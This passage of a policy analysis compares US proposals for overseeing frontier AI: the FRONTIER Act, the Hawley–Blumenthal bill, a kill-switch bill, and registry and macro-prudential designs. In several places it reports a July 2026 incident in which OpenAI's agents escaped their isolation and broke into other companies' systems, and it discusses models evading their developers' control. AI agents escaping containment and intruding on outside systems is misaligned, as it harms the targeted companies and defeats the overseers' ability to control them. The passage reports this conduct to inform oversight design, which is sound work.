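The fiscal 2027 request could test the money explanation more cleanly. If Congress gave the centre $28 million and left its powers and reporting lines alone, faster or more thorough reviews would suggest that a lack of money had slowed or limited its work. Outsiders could judge the result only if the centre published enough of its work.

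## Who should oversee frontier AI, and with what powers?

Only Congress can give an agency lasting power to hold back a dangerous model, and its members disagree about which agency should get that power. Competing bills would give testing or emergency powers to the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or the Department of Homeland Security. None had become law by early December 2026. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that do not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

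### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan introduced in July, is the most detailed of the bills before the U.S. Congress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases, they reworked parts of an earlier draft over seven weeks of consultation. In the same announcement, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he saw flaws in it.

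The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of such a model would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. It would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day of release.
- A developer with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an auditor each year to check that it followed the plan.
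- A developer with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over the same period would also need a private assessor, licensed by the under secretary, to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

The assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Developers would choose their own assessors, which might tempt an assessor to be lenient to keep a client. To counter this, the bill sets rules on conflicts of interest and requires the under secretary to revoke the licence of an assessor that misses serious problems. But it also protects assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so they would have less to lose from careless work.

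The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. A hearing could shorten that period but not extend it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

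The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers biological weapons, hacking and models that evade their developer's control. However, a model that enabled 1,000 separate attacks costing $10 million each would do $10 billion of damage without any one attack reaching the threshold.

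Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency power. This limit looks like a response to Commerce's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties questioned the controls' legal basis, a legal technology company sued, and Commerce withdrew the controls at the end of the month. Under the bill, the secretary would have to give written reasons and offer a hearing, and a court could review the final order. But an administration could still use export controls if it cited a milder reason, such as an ordinary national security concern.

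The July break-in by OpenAI's agents shows what the reporting duty might add. The AI platform Hugging Face, one of the victims, disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward on July 21, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The bill lists loss of control of a model as a reportable incident, so OpenAI would probably have had to tell the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe its agents had escaped. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

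### An under secretary without an office

The bill gives the under secretary a long list of duties but contains little detail about the office that would carry them out. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the commerce secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, although the Senate confirms all the department's other under secretaries. The post attributes this to a change in drafting. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, confirms that the June draft gave similar duties to the director of Commerce's testing centre, whom the secretary would also have appointed. The July bill changed the official's title and dropped the centre.

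Senate confirmation would make it harder for a secretary to install an unqualified ally, but it can also leave a post empty for months. Trahan's November 2026 revision accepts that trade-off and would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed official.

Another weakness of the July text is that it authorises no funds for the under secretary's work. The fees it would charge large developers would cover only the cost of registering them. If Congress passed the text unchanged, the new regulator could be as short of staff as the testing centre.

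### The rival proposals

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Energy Department evaluate frontier AI instead. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers to take part in the department's testing programme and to hand over a model's code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no action since the bill went to committee in September 2025, so this text appears to be current.

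*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) emphasised that the bill would make developers submit information before deployment. But the bill does not require a model to pass any test, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one that had failed them all. The Energy Department could delay a release only by arguing that the developer had not finished participating, and the bill does not define when participation is complete.

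Another bill, unveiled after the July break-in, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The power would reportedly go to the Department of Homeland Security. If Congress passed both this bill and the FRONTIER Act without reconciling them, the two departments could go to court over which of them could stop a model. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, also from July, would create a framework for testing models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press.

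Anthropic wrote its own draft, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would protect a company from an arbitrary order like the one Anthropic believed it had received in June. But going to court would take time, and few judges could assess a model's abilities without help. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress.

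In the spring, the National Cyber Director's office proposed an evaluation centre under the director of national intelligence. The table compares this plan, which was not a bill, with the two most detailed bills.

| Function | FRONTIER Act, July text | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Intelligence director's centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Under secretary of commerce, through compulsory reports | Energy Department, through compulsory participation | The centre, if developers agree |
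| Evaluating | Private assessors, for the largest developers | Energy Department | The centre |
| Deciding on release | Commerce secretary, for imminent catastrophic risks | None, once the developer takes part | None |
| Enforcing against the developer | Attorney general, with some powers for states | Fines for refusing to take part | None |
| Responding to incidents | Law enforcement, if lives are at risk | None | None |

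### Which agency should lead?

Commerce has the advantage that developers already give its testing centre unreleased models. NIST, which houses the centre, also publishes many of its methods, so outside scientists can find mistakes in them. But companies might be less candid with Commerce if it could also stop a release. Commerce also exists partly to promote American business, and a secretary who wants to sell American AI abroad has a reason to doubt bad news about it. Britain removed a similar conflict of interest at Pirbright by moving inspection out of the department that relied on the laboratory.

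The intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that a civilian tester cannot easily learn. A model's ability to break into a practice network matters less if every hostile state can already do the same, and the NSA is better placed than NIST to know whether they can. Commerce objected that companies would be reluctant to volunteer their models to intelligence agencies. The proposed centre would have been especially vulnerable to such reluctance because it would have relied on voluntary participation.

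The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection. It argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake under Executive Order 14409, because the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Treasury and CISA also help set the standard under the order, but that would leave them poorly placed to notice its flaws.

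The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources. A harder problem is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would be choosing the NSA's critics from among its own contractors, who might hesitate to tell an important customer that its benchmark was wrong.

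If the Energy Department oversaw frontier AI, the same laboratories could test for nuclear, biological and cyber dangers, using secrets they already hold. They also have long experience of studying weapons. But the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the department look for other harms too, including harm to civil liberties, economic competition and labour markets. A nuclear laboratory has no special knowledge of these subjects, and work on them could distract it from the tests it does best.

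Homeland Security is best suited to emergency response. Through CISA, it already helps agencies, hospitals and power companies deal with attacks, so it might see the effects of a dangerous model before Commerce did. But an emergency agency is most useful after harm has begun, when it may be too late to shut a model down, especially if people have downloaded its weights. CISA is also still rebuilding after losing staff in 2025.

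### One model, two dangers

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its own tests show that the model can break into hospital networks and help a moderately skilled biologist make a virus spread more easily. The developer thinks its safeguards will prevent misuse. How far would this warning get under each oversight design, if that design had been in force for several years?

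*Commerce.* Under the FRONTIER Act, an alarming test result is not in itself a critical safety incident, so the developer would not have to report it within 72 hours. It could publish its report on the model as late as the day of release. The government's best chance of learning of the result sooner would be through the private assessor, which could see the developer's records and would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then stop the release.

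The process is most likely to stall when the assessor evaluates the pathogen work. To judge how dangerous the model's advice is, the assessor would need to know whether that advice works and whether people could find it elsewhere. The government may hold secret information that would help answer both questions. The assessor could hire specialists, but the bill specifies no role for the Energy Department's laboratories or the NSA. If the assessor wrongly concluded that the safeguards were adequate, the secretary might never receive a warning.

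The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would handle evaluation better. The Department of Energy could demand the model's weights, test for both dangers in classified laboratories and give the developer a formal report. It could not then stop the release, because the developer would have met its obligation by taking part. The energy secretary could ask the Commerce Department to use export controls, but these might not keep the model from American users.

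*Intelligence.* If the centre sat under the intelligence director, the process could stall unless the developer volunteered the model. Given the model, the centre would probably judge the hacking danger well but would need help from biologists elsewhere in government. Classification could also make it harder to warn hospitals or the companies that make DNA to order. The director could not stop the release, so someone would have to persuade an official with the power to do so.

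Energy's testers and Commerce's emergency power would together cover more of the problem than either department could alone. Energy would also need a reliable way to pass warnings to Commerce, since a model might otherwise be released before a warning arrived. The FRONTIER Act gives private assessors a deadline for alerting the secretary, and Congress could impose the same deadline on the Energy Department.

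### Response plans agreed in advance

If the model reached the public anyway, hospitals, cloud companies and several agencies would have to act at once, perhaps without knowing each other's plans. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI policy concentrates on preventing such events and neglects preparing for them. Each organisation has a reason to leave preparation to others, because whoever prepares pays the cost while everyone shares the benefits.

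Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that escapes its developer's control.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps and conflicts.
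4. Exercises and real incidents lead the panel to revise the scenarios.

For example, a cloud company might plan to suspend a customer's account if a model running there attacked hospitals, while a hospital that relied on software in the same account might assume the software would stay online. Comparing the plans would reveal the conflict before an emergency. The registry could also expose the problem Buzbee described, in which each agency waits for another. The FBI, CISA and Commerce might, for instance, all file plans that begin with another agency taking charge.

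Companies may not want to file honest plans, because vague promises leave them freer to act. Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with government contracts or access to public computing power, and having organisations post bonds that they would lose if they broke their promises. The proposal draws on practice in nuclear safety, pandemic preparation and cybersecurity, but Mengesha reports no trial of the registry itself. A plan's usefulness also depends on the scenario it was written for, and a new kind of AI failure might not match any of the scenarios. The registry would help with responding to incidents and, to some extent, with noticing gaps, but stopping a release would require a separate power.

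### A coordinator modelled on financial regulation

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) borrows from the rules that governments adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors had checked banks one by one and missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta thinks AI oversight misses shared risks in the same way. A way around one company's safeguards may work on its competitors' models too, but no single company can see that.

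In this design, developers and independent researchers would report dangerous findings to a government coordinator. The coordinator would look for patterns across companies and pass each report to one of four expert groups, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. Each group would have a response plan ready and could take an extreme case to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. The model in the scenario would fall under two of the groups, so someone would have to decide which was in charge.

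The second half of the design would set stricter controls for riskier models, much as regulators require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. It covers models that companies use internally and relies on three measures. The first estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is how independently the model can act, and *R* is how many systems and people it can reach. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1. A model with *C* = 10²⁷, *A* = 0.8 and *R* = 0.5 would score 4 × 10²⁶. If the developer isolated the model so that *R* fell to 0.001, the score would be 500 times lower.

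The July break-in shows a danger in that calculation, because OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated and still reached other companies' systems. Mehta would limit the problem by setting a minimum value of *R* for very capable models and recalculating the score whenever their reach changed. The minimum would have to be high enough to account for a possible escape.

The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and for those with fuller access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 500 hours by fully independent testers would count as 500 if they could examine the model's internals, but as 100 if they could only send it questions. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A poor result could lead to tighter isolation, fewer tools for the model, slower deployment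 or more audits.

Mehta suggests starting with a voluntary pilot in which Commerce's export-control bureau receives the reports and its testing centre evaluates them. Neither has the legal authority to require reports or punish a company for withholding them. America's Financial Stability Oversight Council similarly cannot compel action on most risks.

Mehta also warns that the coordinator could become a threat. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, pressure companies to help intelligence agencies or install secret access, or punish those that had lost political favour. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. To reduce this risk, Mehta would limit by law what officials could do with the reports, keep model weights and user data out of them, allow appeals to the courts, and end the coordinator's mandate unless Congress renewed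 it. A voluntary system would need these protections from the start, because a later government could make it compulsory.

Mehta also acknowledges that the comparison with banking is imperfect. Nobody can measure a model's abilities as reliably as auditors can check a bank's accounts, so precise-looking scores could give officials false confidence. Governments also have no equivalent of central banks' crisis lending for a model that is spreading out of control.

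### The same argument in Congress

Responsibility for AI is also divided among congressional committees. House leaders sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan. A month earlier, the Science Committee had approved Obernolte's other bill, which would give the federal testing centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

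The two bills are poorly coordinated. The text from the House Science Committee (2026) would put the centre inside NIST, overseen by the under secretary of commerce for standards. The FRONTIER Act would put a different under secretary in charge of regulation and does not mention the centre. If both became law as written, the government's testers and its AI regulator would work in the same department under different officials, and neither bill would require the testers to report alarming results to the regulator.

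Jurisdiction also affects which members of Congress would hear about an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to send each emergency order to the commerce and judiciary committees of both chambers within three days. The list omits the intelligence, homeland security and armed services committees, which oversee the agencies most likely to understand an attack. It also omits the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, although a different committee oversees the Energy Department, which would run the bill's programme.
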